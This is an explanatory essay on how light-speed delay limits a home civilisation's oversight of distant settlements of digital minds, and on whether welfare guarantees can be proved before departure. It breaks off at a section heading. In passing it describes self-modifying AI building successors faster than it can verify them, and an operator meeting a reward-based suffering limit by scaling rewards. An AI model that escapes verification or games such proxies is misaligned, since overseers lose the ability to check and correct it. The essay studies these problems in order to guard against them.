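# Light-speed delay and design-time guarantees for minds in distant star systems

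## What home can and cannot do across light-years

An interstellar settlement is a community living around a star other than the Sun, and none exists yet. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, mentions concepts ranging from swarms of tiny laser-driven probes to "worldships", in which generations of a small population would live and die on the way. The settlers might be human, but many might also be digital minds, which run on computers and may have begun as copies of human brains or as artificial intelligence.

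The civilisation that sends a settlement ("home") may want a promise to hold there after the ships have gone, above all that no mind will suffer intensely. On Earth, authorities back such promises with remote oversight. They watch, send orders, impose penalties and, as a last resort, use force. Between stars, each of these takes years because nothing travels faster than light. Home could instead rely on a design-time guarantee, an assurance fixed before departure that a system will keep a stated property for as long as it runs. Or it could send monitors, rules and institutions with the settlement to oversee it locally. A small literature on how to choose between these approaches or combine them draws on engineering, law, history and moral philosophy.

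### The delays

The one-way delay, D, is the time a signal takes to arrive. For the Moon the European Space Agency, ESA, puts it at about 1.3 seconds, with digital signal processing adding more in practice. For Mars NASA's *Space Communications* gives four to 24 minutes, though the distances on the same page, 35 million and 250 million miles, work out at 3.1 and 22.4. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026, as Gohd (2026) reported in *1 light-day from Earth!*. After that the scale jumps. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is about 4.25 light-years away, and the Milky Way is more than 100,000 light-years across, according to WorldAtlas' *What Is The Closest Star?*

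| Where | One-way delay (D) | Soonest that an order from home can answer an event (2D) |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | 3.1 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | 22.4 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Voyager 1 | 1 day | 2 days |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |

The last column counts from the event. If something goes wrong at time zero, the news reaches home at D, and an order sent at once arrives at 2D. A ship that leaves the day the news reaches home and travels at a fraction v of the speed of light arrives at D + D/v. For Proxima, a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed, far faster than anything yet flown, would arrive nearly 47 years after the event.

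### Detecting, commanding, punishing, intervening

Delay limits detection less than it limits home's other options. A settlement near Proxima could transmit a full record of itself every day, and home could read each one four and a quarter years later. But home would mostly depend on what the settlement sends. A telescope might pick up a vast building programme, but the worst harms to digital minds would happen inside computers. Forethought, the research organisation that published *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), illustrates this with a bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Andy promises to run copies of Earl, but Earl cannot easily check, because from space a computer full of Earls looks much like one full of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Presumably a computer full of misery would also look similar.

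Command fails at much shorter delays, and human spaceflight gives a rough idea of how short. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) describes the International Space Station as very nearly flown from the ground, where more than 80 specialists at any moment are reading its data, planning responses and checking the crew's work. The paper uses incidents from the station and the Apollo flights to estimate which tasks the ground would lose as the round-trip delay grew. At about three seconds, the crew takes over piloting. At five to ten seconds, the ground can no longer reliably catch mistakes as they happen, and at one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone. At around ten minutes, all the minute-to-minute running of the mission probably has to move on board. The thresholds above three seconds are informed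 guesses, since no crewed mission has flown with delays that long.

One of their cases shows why orders become outdated. In 2013 a cooling loop on the station shut down, and controllers restarted it from the ground during a long and messy diagnosis. Parisi and colleagues replayed the first two hours with a 20-minute lag each way and concluded that controllers would not risk sending commands "in the blind" to a vehicle whose present state they did not know. Every command to Proxima would be sent in the blind, based on information that would be eight and a half years old when the command arrived. As an essay in The Space Review puts it, "Command becomes anticipation." Home can still send things that keep their value in transit, such as laws, discoveries, designs and warnings, much as ground teams on a Mars mission would continue planning and analysis, but the settlers will decide whether to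 act on any of it.

Punishment is supposed to give distant minds a reason to comply. A penalty that arrives eight and a half years after the offence might still deter a mind that expects to live for centuries, so punishment may still work around the nearest stars, though slowly. By radio, however, home can punish only by withholding what it would otherwise send, such as knowledge, software or its half of a trade. In Forethought's example, Earl honours his side of a bargain for two million years before he hears that Andy has cheated, and Andy keeps everything he gained in the meantime. Someone must also be willing to carry out the punishment, and a settlement's neighbours may well prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave a distant offender alone.

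Force is home's last and slowest option. A fleet sent to Proxima at a tenth of light speed would meet a society that had grown for nearly five more decades. Forethought raises the possibility that space is "defence dominant", meaning that a star system can hold off outside attackers with modest resources. Nobody knows whether this is true. If it is, it would help keep the peace between star systems, but it would be terrible for victims inside a cruel one, because nobody outside could stop what was being done to them.

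How much the delay matters depends on how fast the harm unfolds. A decline that takes a century leaves time for about a dozen exchanges between home and Proxima. But a digital mind could run a thousand times faster than a human one, and it would then experience 8,500 years between the start of a torment and the earliest possible reply from home.

### A law that assumes someone is watching

Existing space law depends on a kind of oversight that light-speed delay weakens. Its foundation is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds every state able to launch spacecraft. Article VI makes states responsible for their nationals' activities in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private ventures. Article VIII gives the state that registers a spacecraft continuing "jurisdiction and control" over it and its personnel. Article XII opens stations, installations and vehicles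 on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other states, who must give reasonable notice before they visit.

All of these articles apply around other stars as much as around the Sun. Haqq-Misra finds the authorization requirement in Article VI easy to satisfy, since states already license launches from their territory. Nobody has settled what continuing supervision would require on a long voyage, and he doubts that governments could supervise even a settlement on Mars by constant monitoring. He thinks some remote supervision of an interstellar mission might still be possible, and that the first such missions would set the practice. He is more doubtful about inspection, because Article XII provides for visits, and sending a representative to another star may be infeasible. No state has yet invoked Article XII, so even its ordinary conditions are unclear. Its wording also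 covers only facilities on celestial bodies, which leaves out a ship in flight between stars.

Article XVI of the treaty is also poorly suited to these distances. It lets a state withdraw on one year's notice, so a sponsoring government could leave more than three years before its settlers near Proxima heard that it planned to. The nearest thing to a welfare clause is Article V, which requires states to help astronauts in an accident or emergency and to report anything they discover in space that could endanger astronauts' lives or health. The treaty does not define "astronaut", so it is unclear whether settlers would count. The status of digital minds is even less clear, because Article VIII distinguishes objects, which have owners, from personnel, and a digital mind in a ship's computer might fall into either category.

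Haqq-Misra's working hypothesis is that new space treaties will fail to attract the states that matter. He bases this on the Moon Agreement, which no state with launch capability has ratified, and the Law of the Sea Convention, which the United States has not joined. He also expects communication delays to force some autonomy in decisions on any interstellar mission. If he is right about both, a sender who wants a promise kept will need some means other than existing law.

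### Why anyone would want a guarantee

The demand comes mostly from people who prioritise preventing suffering. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argued that spreading into space would multiply computation enormously and that some of that computation would involve suffering. A civilisation with the energy of whole stars might simulate the evolution of animals, most of which die young and painfully. It might also run vast numbers of learning programs similar enough to the brain's pain systems that they suffer too. He put the chance that human colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces at around 70%, without counting happiness. That estimate is a personal judgement, but others also take the mechanisms behind it seriously. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, lists among the dangers that designers will optimise digital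 minds for usefulness and neglect their welfare, that the minds' experience may be neutral or negative by default, and that training itself may be unpleasant.

Despite these premises, Tomasik advises against campaigning to keep humanity at home. He reasons that somebody will probably go anyway, and that those who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the power. Suffering reducers would do better to let others spread in exchange for strong safety measures. The obvious measure is a welfare floor, a minimum below which no mind's experience may fall.

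Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the general reason why rivals might both sign: a compromise can be worth more to each side, on average, than a winner-takes-all fight. To make the condition exact, suppose the suffering reducers have a chance p of stopping expansion altogether, and a floor would reduce the expansionists' hoped-for gains by a share c and prevent a share f of the suffering. If the two sides fight, the expansionists can expect 1 − p of their hoped-for gains, and the suffering reducers can expect to prevent a share p of the suffering. If they agree on a floor, the figures are 1 − c and f. Both sides do better by agreeing whenever c < p < f. With invented values of c = 1%, p = 5% and f = 50%, agreeing raises the expansionists' expected gains from 95% to 99% of what they hope for, and the expected share of suffering prevented from 5% to 50%.

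But that assumes the floor holds. If it holds only with probability q, it is worth q × f to the suffering reducers, and they should sign only when this exceeds p. With the numbers above, even a floor with a one in five chance of lasting would be better than a fight. If their chance of blocking expansion were 30%, they would need more than 60% confidence in the floor. This confidence matters even more because the expansionists get what they want on launch day, while the suffering reducers depend on the floor holding for all the time that follows, and they have nothing left to withhold once the ships are out of reach.

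Some on the other side do not accept that there is anything to bargain about. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, grants that suffering risks belong in any strategic discussion but warns that sceptical arguments could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. *The nutshell kings* (2022) more bluntly traces the worry to negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering takes priority over creating happiness, and holds that adherents of other moral theories need not follow arguments built on it. This objection has force against someone who wants to halt expansion on these grounds alone, but much less against a floor that rules out torture. A person can believe that happiness matters as much as suffering, or that rights matter more than either, and still want that floor, and a bargain of Tomasik's kind presupposes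 that the parties disagree.

### Why minds are harder to vouch for than machines

Design-time guarantees are familiar for fixed machines. A bridge or valve that passes inspection will be the same next year, apart from wear. But the behaviour of a mind that learns will depend partly on experiences that no inspector could have supplied in advance.

Copying adds another difficulty because copies with different experiences may come to want different things, and those keenest to multiply may become the most numerous. This gradual change in what a mind or a society aims at is called value drift. Copying errors are a lesser danger and should be rare, since computers can duplicate a file exactly and check the result.

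A mind that rewrites itself is the hardest case, since each version is in effect a new system that the previous one had to approve. If each rewrite independently has a 0.999 probability of preserving the welfare floor, the chance that the floor survives a thousand rewrites is about 37%. After five thousand, it is below 1%. The risks may not be independent, however, and the calculation would not apply to a mind that could prove each successor safe. But Tomasik relays a suggestion from Caspar Oesterheld that an AI facing rivals might be under pressure to build stronger successors faster than it could verify their goals.

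### Four candidate safeguards

One-time certification is approval before departure with no later inspection by home. Bicycle helmets are certified this way. A laboratory tests the design, a shop sells the helmet, and no official inspects it again. Home has nothing to do after launch, so delay doesn't affect the method. But because there are no later checks, the test has to cover everything the settlers might meet or become.

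Runtime assurance pairs a less trusted system with a trusted monitor, which switches to a simple, safe fallback before the system crosses a limit. Similarly, a driving instructor with his own brake pedal lets the pupil drive but stops the car if a collision is coming. He must recognise danger in time, and stopping must be safe, but he need not predict everything the pupil will do. In a settlement, such a monitor would detect danger and intervene in place of home, without the interstellar delay.

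A self-enforcing protocol is an arrangement whose own rules or incentives make cheating impossible or unprofitable, so it does not need punishment from outside. When two children share a cake, for example, one cuts and the other chooses, so the cutter has good reason to cut evenly even without a parent in the room. But such a protocol protects only those who can act within it, and a mind that somebody else runs as a subroutine may be unable to.

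Local institutions are the courts, inspectors, assemblies and similar bodies within the settlement that make, apply and revise rules. A town with its own food inspectors and magistrates can close a filthy kitchen without waiting for the capital. Such bodies can perform all four functions of oversight and respond to problems nobody foresaw. But they can also repeal the floor, which is why there is a proposal to send a resident enforcer, an AI with the power to uphold a fixed code, with every settlement.

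## The argument that delay forces reliance on design

The simplest case for relying on one-time certification has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Home's response to an event in the settlement takes effect there at least 2D after the event.
2. Some of the harms that home wants to prevent do their damage sooner than that.
3. A guarantee against a harm requires either that somebody can stop it in time or that the settlement's design keeps it from starting.
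4. Only home can stop it.

Therefore, for those harms, home must rely on the design it approved before departure.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. As far as anyone knows, physics rules out a response in less than 2D. Whether the damage comes sooner depends on the harm, and what a guarantee requires depends on how strict it is. The weakest premise is that only home can stop a harm, because it is false if a settlement has even one police officer who can do so.

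### Which harms home can still correct

A command from home arrives 2D after a harm begins, and a force travelling at a fraction v of light speed arrives after D + D/v. For Proxima, a command arrives after 8.5 years and a force travelling at a tenth of light speed arrives after 46.75 years. These are minimum times, because they assume that the harm is visible as soon as it begins, that home decides at once and that a fleet is standing ready. As v approaches 1, the force's arrival time approaches 2D, so even the fastest ships cannot arrive before a command.

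The same formulas give the maximum distance at which home can still help in time. When a harm takes T years to become irreversible, a command from home arrives in time only if D is less than T/2. A force sent at 0.1c arrives in time only if D is less than T/11.

| Time from the start of the harm to the point of no return | Farthest settlement that a command reaches in time | Farthest settlement that a force at 0.1c reaches in time |
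|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 light-years | 0.09 light-years |
| 10 years | 5 light-years | 0.9 light-years |
| 100 years | 50 light-years | 9 light-years |
| 1,000 years | 500 light-years | 91 light-years |
| 10,000 years | 5,000 light-years | 909 light-years |

Home cannot respond in time to a coup that succeeds within a year in any other star system, since no other star is within half a light-year of the Sun. But if a settlement drifts slowly, with its schools or training methods making its members more indifferent to suffering, and the change takes a century to become entrenched, home can argue against it anywhere within 50 light-years while some members can still be persuaded. The settlers may not listen, though, and beyond about nine light-years home could not use force in time.

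People at home can also correct a fault at almost any distance if the system stops safely. If a computer hosting digital minds halts when it detects a fault, and the halted minds experience nothing, then they lose time but feel no pain while they wait eight and a half years for instructions. Human settlers don't have this option, because they need air and food while they wait. Even for digital minds, something on the spot has to notice the fault and halt the machine, so their safety can't depend only on people at home.

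Delay prevents home from responding effectively to harms that are fast, hidden or irreversible. The clearest example of a fast harm is the torment of a sped-up digital mind. A hidden harm can go unstopped even if it is slow, because home can't learn of it until evidence leaves the settlement, and the culprits may control the transmitter. A second wave of settlement is one of the irreversible harms. If a cruel settlement launches ships that fly as fast as home's, no pursuit from home will catch them in flight.

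Later ships may be faster, however. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects the first interstellar missions to be slow enough for later ones to overtake. A ship at 1% of light speed would need 425 years to reach Proxima. A ship at 10% of light speed that left three centuries later would still arrive more than 80 years before it. So departure may not be the home civilization's last chance to act, at least for early and slow missions. Stone imagines the later travellers inviting the earlier ones into a common system of government, but accepts that a star system might be able to refuse.

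A guarantee that something will never happen also requires prevention, however close the overseer is. If people at home promise that no mind will ever suffer intensely, an hour of torture breaks the promise, and ending the torture does not restore it. Oversight on Earth could not keep this promise either, since police and inspectors often arrive after something has gone wrong. Overseers who step in after suffering begins could still keep a weaker promise, such as that intense suffering will be rare or will never last more than a day.

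### The argument from numbers

The argument so far has concerned a single settlement. Stone considers a galaxy full of them, where a disaster that starts in any one could destroy all the rest. One possible disaster is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at light speed and tear apart all matter in its path. Another is a swarm of self-replicating machines built to hunt down civilisations. Stone argues that even if each settlement is very unlikely to set off such a disaster, with enough settlements and enough time one of them will.

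If each settlement has a chance p of failing in a given century, and failures are independent, the chance that none of N settlements fails is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The philosopher Toby Ord worked through this calculation with numbers in a comment on Stone's essay. If p is one in a million and there are a million settlements, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. With a thousand settlements it would be only 0.1%, and with ten million it would be above 99.99%. To keep the total risk at 1% per century across 100 billion settlements, the risk for each would have to be about one in ten trillion.

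Ord also worked out when spreading stops making a civilisation safer. He supposed that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone, and that survivors can resettle dead planets. The total risk is roughly 0.1^N + N/1,000,000 for N planets. It falls from 10% with one planet to 1% with two, and is lowest, at about seven in a million, with six. Beyond six, each new planet adds more risk than it removes. Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but a turning point appears whenever local disasters are common and universal ones are rare.

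Cruelty does not spread at light speed, so the formula means something different for a welfare floor. If one settlement in a million starts torturing its inhabitants, the others can carry on as before. The 63% is still the right figure for a promise that no settlement will fail. Forethought calls it a "statistical inevitability" that some star system will go badly wrong, given billions of galaxies drifting apart. But someone who wants to minimize suffering also needs to know how many settlements fail and for how long. The expected share that fails in a century is p, however many settlements there are.

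How long failed settlements stay failed depends on repair. Suppose that each century a share p of the sound settlements fail and a share r of the failed ones recover. In the long run, p/(p + r) of all settlements are in a failed state. With p at 1% and no recovery, every settlement eventually fails. If a tenth of the failed settlements recover each century, about 9% are in a failed state at any time, and if half recover, about 2%. Recovery could come from a revolt, a court or a repaired monitor, without help from home.

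#### Are the failures independent?

Independence is a doubtful assumption if settlements share a design. Suppose a million settlements carry the same safeguard, which has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal flaw. The chance of at least one failure is then one in a million, rather than the 63% it would be if failures were independent, but if the flaw exists, every settlement has it. Forethought sees the same trade-off in choosing software for its proposed resident enforcers. Identical copies could all fail together, while each additional design adds another chance of a flaw. If a single failure can destroy everyone, uniformity is safer. The case for variety is stronger for harms that stay within one system, such as most cruelty to digital minds, because variety makes it less likely that every settlement fails at once.

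Ord adds that N should probably be the number of independently governed star systems rather than the number of people. He suggests that a well-governed system need not be as dangerous as its most reckless citizen, because it can restrain him. Doubling a settlement's population might therefore add much less risk than founding a second settlement. It also follows that p depends partly on how well settlements govern themselves, which people at home may be able to influence before the settlers leave.

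#### Does the risk stay constant?

The formula also assumes a fixed p. In Ord's view, a civilisation that wants to survive indefinitely must cut its risk by some constant fraction every century. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the total risk over all future time is just under 10%. If it stays at 1%, disaster is eventually certain. Settlers might not keep improving for that long, since value drift could raise the risk as easily as learning lowers it.

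It is also unclear whether p describes a real frequency. One reader referred Stone to David Johnston's *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, which warns against extrapolating a degree of belief over many periods as if it were a coin's known bias. The difference is large here. Suppose there is a 90% chance that physics forbids a certain disaster, and a 10% chance that each settlement has a one-in-100,000 risk of causing it every century. The average risk per settlement is still one in a million. But the chance of disaster among a million settlements is about 10%, and adding more settlements cannot raise it above 10%.

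Stone replied that a galactic civilisation would need a coin that always lands heads, and might be unable to tell it from one that does so 99.9999999% of the time. That is a fair answer if the goal is certainty, but it does not justify the 63% figure, which assumes that each settlement's risk is known and independent of the others. Doubts about a welfare floor also often apply to many settlements at once. If nobody knows whether a widely used type of digital mind can suffer, the risks in a thousand settlements that run it are not independent.

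#### Can one failure destroy everyone?

Other commenters on Stone's essay doubted that a single settlement could bring down the rest. Lukas Finnveden thought defence would more likely than not beat attack between stars, because an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a small, distant target, and a target that moves unpredictably is hard to hit. Another, Sharmake, argued that most of the disasters the essay lists either allow a defence or depend on shaky physics, and proposed calling them "unacknowledged tail risks". Stone was only just over 50% confident that the essay's title was true.

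Jelle Donders raised the possibility that civilisation could outrun the danger, with probes flying apart at nearly twice the speed of light. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds do not add that way. Two probes that leave a common point in opposite directions at 0.7c move apart at about 0.94c relative to each other, so a signal from either can still reach the other. Donders conceded that only a thin, fleeing shell of civilisation might survive a disaster moving at light speed.

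Ord suggested making most settlements incapable of causing a universal disaster. They might be uninhabited, for example, or have comfortable but simple technology, or have inhabitants who live in virtual worlds and cannot affect anything outside. Such virtual worlds would protect the rest of the galaxy, but whoever runs the machines could still harm the inhabitants, which is the greater worry for a welfare floor.

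### Whether distance defeats any common authority

Phil Torres also argues from distance, but draws on political theory instead of probability. *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), a summary for the magazine Nautilus of a paper in the journal *Futures*, predicts that settlers on different worlds will diverge in body, mind and culture until they can no longer understand or trust one another. Each will arm in case the others attack, and will mistake the others' defences for preparations to attack. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people escape this trap by submitting to a common power, which he called Leviathan. Torres thinks the stars are too far apart for such a power to be possible.

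Police who arrive three weeks after a robbery are of little use, and a cosmic police force would arrive far later. Torres gives the example of Gliese 581 d, a reported planet about 20 light-years away. A ship leaving in 2018 at a quarter of light speed would arrive in about 2098, and Earth would learn of its safe arrival in 2118. If the ship were responding to an emergency on the planet, the news would first have to reach Earth, so help would arrive about a century after the event. Torres also doubts that deterrence could take Leviathan's place.

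The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), reduces the argument to two premises. Peace in space requires some kind of interstellar Leviathan, and nobody can build one, so settlers cannot exclude catastrophic war. Danaher notes that this conclusion is modest, since it does not make war likely. He suspects that isolation would reduce conflict, because Hobbes's trap requires rivals who compete for the same scarce resources, and settlements 200 light-years apart would have little reason to care what the others were doing. That indifference may reassure anyone worried about war, but it would leave the victims of a cruel settlement without help from its neighbours.

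In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković first objects to treating all distances alike. Within the solar system, delays of minutes or hours are trivial. Between neighbouring stars, delays of years or decades resemble those ancient empires faced, especially if people come to live much longer. He thinks delays must reach millennia before any of the consequences Torres describes follow, and then only some do.

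The comparison with empires is a good objection to the claim that distance makes any common authority impossible. It is less reassuring if the distant minds think a thousand times faster than those governing them, because an empire's subjects and rulers thought at about the same speed. Empires also kept governors and soldiers in the provinces, who could act before the capital heard of any trouble.

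Ćirković also thinks interstellar war would make little sense. Defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance and supply, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Anyone who wanted resources could instead get them from billions of undefended stars. If he is right, the wars Torres describes are less likely, but so is a rescue by a fleet from home.

Ćirković and Torres also disagree about what sort of minds would live in distant star systems. Ćirković holds that aggression and territoriality are products of natural selection, and that postbiological minds would shed them. Torres holds that selection will continue wherever beings vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates. Digital minds that copy themselves could meet all three conditions, so the end of biology would not by itself end selection. But selection for copying need not produce cruelty,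 and neither author shows whether it would.

Ćirković's sharpest objection is that if diversity leads to war, it does so on Earth as well as in space, so Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing it everywhere. He blames the worst atrocities in history on attempts to impose uniformity. A welfare floor would require much less than uniformity, since settlers could differ in almost every respect and still be forbidden to torture. The objection still raises a concern about enforcement, because a power strong enough to uphold the floor might also be strong enough to impose a great deal more.

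Torres's argument applies best to wars between settlements, where keeping the peace would require authority over both sides. Protecting the minds within one settlement requires authority only in that settlement, so a local government could do it even if no government ruled all the settlements.

### Correction that does not come from home

The simple argument also leaves out local enforcement. Its first three premises show at most that home cannot stop certain harms in time. The conclusion that nobody can stop them depends on the fourth premise, which several of the writers most worried about distance reject. Forethought argues that punishment across millions of light-years is doomed and infers that "swift justice must be local". A commenter called Buck similarly suggested to Stone that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them from breaking the law. Finnveden agreed, and expected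 interstellar travel to be slow and difficult enough for very capable AI to arrive first and help work out the details. Stone proposes a system of government that spreads with the settlers or ahead of them.

Home could station a fleet near Proxima in advance, which would cut the response time from 46.75 years to days or weeks. But asking home whether to act would take another eight and a half years, so the commanders would have to judge for themselves, in effect as an armed local institution.

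Messages from home would also keep arriving. They would come too late to stop a particular crime, but many failures recur. If people at home discover that a common type of digital mind suffers when its operators believed it did not, a warning sent at once would reach Proxima in 4.25 years. They would not have to wait for news from the settlement before sending it, and it could spare every such mind created after it arrived. Local monitors might also accept such updates if they could tell genuine messages from forgeries.

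A defender of the original argument might answer that home designs the monitors, constables and fleets it sends, so it still relies on design. This is true in a sense, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because certifying that a body can recognise and stop cruelty takes far less foresight than certifying that a settlement will never become cruel.

The defender could also replace the fourth premise with a better one, that only home can be trusted to stop the harm. Local judges may come to share the settlers' prejudices, and a monitor may miss the same errors as the system it watches. Home would at least be free of local pressures, although distance would not make it wise or kind. The argument would then depend on whether local correctors can stay trustworthy for centuries, which light-speed delay does not determine. Home would still have to choose the first correctors before the ships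 left, and if it chose badly, the power to correct harm would already belong to people or systems that could not be trusted with it.

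## What can be proved or tested before departure

Before the ships leave, those at home have to decide whether to trust a design, which may be for a whole settlement or only for the monitors that travel with it. They can try to prove that the design will keep a property such as the welfare floor, or run it many times and look for failures. Whatever they approve must then survive centuries of copying and learning.

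### Proving that a property survives every change

A chess bishop that starts on a white square will still be on a white square after any number of moves, because every diagonal move ends on the colour where it began. We can know this without foreseeing the game. Mathematicians call such a property an invariant. They prove that a property is invariant by showing that it holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves it, so it holds after any number of changes.

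A settlement of self-modifying minds might have a rule that no new version of a mind may run until a checker has accepted a proof that the version respects the floor and doesn't alter the checker. This keeps a tiny risk at each rewrite from accumulating until failure is almost certain after several thousand rewrites. People at home must still trust the proof's assumptions, such as that the hardware works as described, but they don't take a new risk with each rewrite.

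Home cannot build a checker that correctly decides, for every possible mind, whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why by constructing a program that defeats any proposed checker. The program runs a copy of the checker on its own code, then makes the result wrong by doing something forbidden if the result is "safe" and behaving perfectly if it is "unsafe".

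*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the result to systems that change themselves. Suppose a rule turns each version of a program into the next, and can turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under mild technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program that is safe now, whether its next version will also be safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through one change, instead of to safety itself.

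Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. It therefore does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. For example, a program might add one answer to a table every day, always a number between 0 and 1, and reply to questions by looking them up. Its behaviour never stops changing, but one can easily prove that it will never answer 2. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if designers limit a system to a small, fixed set of safe changes, though this rules out some ways of improving it.

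Melo and colleagues recommend building systems to be provable from the start. Designers begin with components proved to have the required property and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems with the property, and people at home can refuse to send any others. That rule will exclude some safe designs because nobody has found a proof for them, but this is acceptable if the alternative is a mistake no one at home can reverse.

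The whole system needs its own proof, in addition to proofs of its parts. Melo and colleagues point out that a component that always finishes its work may never finish once it is put in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps acting on its own results. Real computers are finite, so checking every case could in principle replace a proof, but this is impractical because a component with just a 300-bit input has more possible inputs than the observable universe has atoms.

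Rice's theorem may not apply to a welfare floor. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem cannot settle in general whether a machine's traits are undecidable. The theorem concerns what a program computes, and suffering may depend on how it computes. Two programs could give identical answers, one by looking them up and the other by simulating a brain in agony. If suffering does depend on how a program computes, a guarantee about outward behaviour would not rule it out. Suffering would also be hard to detect, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever run a particular piece of its own code.

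### Whether a mind can trust its successor

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial code contains an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the code itself and a utility function, which scores outcomes. The searcher generates candidate rewrites and attempts proofs about them. When it proves that making a rewrite now has higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged, the machine makes the rewrite. A rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

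A Gödel machine with a welfare floor in its utility function would weigh every rewrite against the floor. It would also have to ignore any improvement it could not prove useful, even a real one. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, since humans could do little with such an improvement either. But people often accept changes without proof, and the pressure from rivals that Oesterheld described could push a settlement to do the same.

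There is a further difficulty when the successor will itself act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose a parent reasons in a formal system T and wants to build a child that also reasons in T. The child will take an action whenever it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. Before approving the child, the parent wants to establish the following for every action the child might consider:

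If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

A parent that reasons in a formal system T cannot prove, in general, that every action its child proves safe in T is safe. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which shows that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", it can already prove P. So the parent can vouch for the child's future proofs only in cases where it could prove the action safe itself. It would have to think through everything the child might do, which defeats the purpose of building a child to face the unknown.

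The parent can approve a child that uses a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. But then each generation must use a weaker system than the last. A mind that starts with a hundred levels of strength can approve only a hundred generations, and a settlement may need thousands. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around this obstacle in simple settings, but did not solve it for agents that reason with probabilities, as any agent in a real star system would.

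Unlike the problem Rice's theorem poses, this one would remain even if every safe change had a short, easy proof, because it arises when a reasoner endorses its own standard of proof. People at home can avoid it by never letting the settlers change the checker. They can satisfy themselves that the checker's logic is sound, so the settlers don't have to prove it. But then the settlers can never adopt a better logic, even if they discover one, and somebody has to protect the checker from them.

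### The missing definition

Specialists could once spend years writing a proof in enough detail for a computer to check each step, and that labor was a serious objection to relying on proofs. AI systems now do much of the work, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small, simple program checks it. People at home could therefore probably prove a great deal about a settlement's software, provided they could state what they wanted to prove.

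For the welfare floor, it can't. A formal version might look like this:

If a process in the settlement is a mind, its suffering is always below the limit L.

Nobody has a definition of "mind" or "suffering" that a proof checker could use. Melo and colleagues face a similar problem. Their scheme can guarantee that a system's outputs will always satisfy a "judge function", a program that accepts or rejects each output, but they name writing that function as the main practical difficulty. Schmidhuber's machine likewise needs a formally defined utility function before it starts.

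Even a concrete goal is hard to specify in terms of an agent's model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, consider an agent whose task is to produce diamond. Chemists can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. But the agent may represent the world in some other way, perhaps through quantum physics, in which nothing is labelled "atom". Somebody must say which patterns in the agent's model count as atoms before the agent can use the definition. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem. A goal about suffering is even harder to specify because suffering doesn't yet have an agreed definition.

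Designers at home could instead prove a limit on a stand-in for suffering, such as the negative reward signal that a learning mind receives. A program can measure that signal exactly. But halving every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, so an operator could meet the limit by scaling down the rewards, perhaps without making the mind's experience any milder. A much more promising option is to ban every kind of mind except those on an approved list, which a checker could enforce by comparing files. However, the list would reflect what the designers understood about suffering at launch, and the approved minds would keep changing as they learned.

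A proof also covers only the system it describes. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell, published in 2002, in which a program used trial and error to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A proof about the circuit on paper would have missed this, because the paper design didn't include those computers. Similarly, a flawless proof about a settlement's official computers wouldn't cover an unofficial one built by a settler.

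### How long a test would have to run

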